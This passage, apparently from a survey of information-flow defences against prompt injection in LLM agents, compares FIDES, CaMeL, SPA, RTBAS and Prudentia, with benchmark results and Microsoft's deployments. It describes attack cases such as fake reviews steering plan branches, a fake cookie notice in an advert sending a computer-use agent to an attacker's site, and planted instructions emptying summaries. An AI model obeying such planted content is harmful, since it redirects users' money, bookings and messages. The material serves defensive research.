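| FIDES | Books if the policy accepts a one-bit answer from untrusted text | Blocks the call or asks, if the policy requires a trusted name | Has to open the page, after which every consequential call needs approval |
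| CaMeL | The plan contains both branches, and the reviews can decide which one runs | Blocks the call or asks, if the policy requires a trusted source | Stalls, because the planner has not read the steps |
| SPA | Rejects the plan | Rejects the plan | Stalls, for the same reason |
| Permissive propagation with regeneration | Asks, if the estimator correctly keeps the untrusted label | Asks, if the estimator is correct | Asks about each consequential call, if the estimator is correct |

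If the estimator wrongly clears the page, regeneration produces a call that ignores it, while relabelling only gives up the guarantee.

FIDES and CaMeL can complete the yes-or-no task without asking, but then a fake review can determine the outcome. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering, meaning that untrusted data can affect which of a plan's existing paths is followed but cannot add a new one. The danger depends on what the paths contain. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The plans routinely included a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and a click on it took the agent to an attacker's website. They had left out CaMeL's tool policies because a click at a given screen position has no fixed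 meaning that a policy could check.

A designer can limit the damage by restricting the form of the quarantined model's answer. FIDES can include the answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a choice from a short list but not free text. In the version with a name, the quarantined model could choose from the hotels on the company's travel page. A dishonest reviewer might get the wrong hotel booked, but could not send the company's money to one outside the list. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a similar rule in an earlier defence for agents that use web pages. That defence accepts yes-or-no answers, numbers, dates and choices from a list, and requires the user to approve free text.

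The version with instructions has no such fix, because the page supplies the actions themselves. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of questions for the user. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES and can ask the user to endorse a text once, before the agent opens it. A to-do list with ten consequential items then needs one decision instead of ten, but the user has to notice if an attacker has added an eleventh.

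*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that RTBAS and CaMeL both fall back on asking the user in such cases. It describes the area's deepest open problem as the lack of a principled account of which of these tasks can be secured.

None of these designs guarantees an accurate summary, either. An email can contain an instruction to return an empty summary, and if the quarantined model follows it, FIDES will send that summary on unless the policy requires a trusted message.

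### What hiding costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks. The last two columns include policy checks, and with those checks no real attack succeeded.

| Suite | No defence | Conservative propagation | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
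| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |

FIDES beat conservative propagation by 8 percentage points on average. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policy let most tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked, so hiding text gained nothing. GPT-4o also often handled the variables badly there. The reasoning model o1 handled them better, and the average lead rose to 16 points.

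FIDES's average completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks, was about 52%, compared with 82% for the undefended agent. Zhong and colleagues reported a much smaller loss for RTBAS with the same model. That seems to favour influence estimation, but the two teams used different labels and policies, and on Slack FIDES completed more tasks than RTBAS did with either screener. A fair comparison would need to run both systems under the same labels.

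In a test of SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, planning before reading untrusted text stopped nearly every attack, even without label checks. Four of 949 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 53.0% of tasks. Adding label checks stopped those four attacks but reduced task completion to 29.0%.

The checks still have a use. The test's attackers planted instructions, which don't change a fixed plan, but an agent following a fixed plan could still send money to a false account number in an invoice that the user has asked it to pay. The SPA paper suggests recovering some of the lost tasks by labelling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument of a tool, or endorsing data after an explicit check.

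The methods compare differently when measured by confirmations rather than by tasks the agent completed alone. Kolluri and colleagues added up the approvals an agent would need across all its completed AgentDojo tasks, assuming that the user always agreed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential call needed 48.2 on average. Conservative propagation needed 32.4 and FIDES 18.8, with similar completion rates. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7% of tasks, while Prudentia needed 19.2 and completed 73.2%. The comparison did not include a permissive method, so it is unknown how many more confirmations an influence estimate would save.

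### Graded labels

Hiding text avoids the problem of tracking labels through a model but does not solve it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three research directions. The first is to measure how the output changes when inputs are removed or altered, as the rerun methods do. The second is to understand the model's internals well enough to build a simplified algorithm that ordinary methods can track labels through. The third is to replace yes-or-no labels with graded ones that record how much information an output carries about each source.

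A booking might carry a label such as "1 bit from the reviews, 12 bits from the travel page", and the booking tool could set a limit on untrusted bits. GIF's scores are one attempt to supply such numbers. FIDES's typed answers are a cruder way to limit influence, but the limit is more certain. A yes or no cannot carry more than one bit whatever the attacker writes, whereas GIF's guarantee covers only small changes. Either kind of limit has to count repeated answers, because the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the reviews can carry ten bits into the plan.

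In their survey of agent defences, Kim and colleagues consider neither approach ready. They write that repeated model runs and hidden variables add substantial running time, and that conservative labels may make agents unusable without safe, automatic rules for relaxing the labels. They also note that splitting an agent into isolated parts makes it less useful.

### What developers have shipped

Information-flow control is still rare in products. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found it in none.

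Microsoft has since released two experimental versions of FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES had become part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. This version hides untrusted results by default, and developers can have it ask the user when a call violates a policy. If a developer turns hiding off, one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted. Microsoft acknowledges that this can be too strict and is considering labels for individual messages, or labels that weaken over time. Data without a label counts as trusted and public, as in RTBAS.

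The other version, used in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI, keeps one label for the whole context and raises it after each tool result, according to Microsoft's *Moving toward secure, autonomous agents* (2026). GitHub's tool server supplies the labels, marking files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted but private. Neither version estimates which inputs influenced an output.

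### Using both

The two approaches complement each other, because influence estimates are most useful once a model has opened a hidden text. Suppose the assistant opens the reviews to check for complaints about the lift, then fills in an expense form using only the company's own records. FIDES would still label the form untrusted. The framework could accommodate a further step that regenerates the form without the reviews, which would restore its trusted label.

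The same step could reduce how often the user has to confirm a call. When a policy requires confirmation, the application can first write the call again using only permitted inputs. If the new call matches the original, the application can run the new one without asking. Otherwise, it can show the user both versions, for example the Harbour and the Grand. Skipping the question because an estimator gave the reviews a low score would be much riskier, because the application would then be running the original call with only its label changed.

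An example in the Microsoft post shows where this would help with confidential data. Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written. After the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read anything it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. The restriction is right if the reply contains the figures. But if Marco only asked when a meeting is, the agent could write the reply again from only the emails Marco may read, and send it without asking.

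Influence estimates can also be used without enforcing anything. Cai and colleagues, for example, designed NeuroTaint to examine logs after a run. If the estimator misses the review page, the investigator may look in the wrong place, but the mistake does not authorise a booking.
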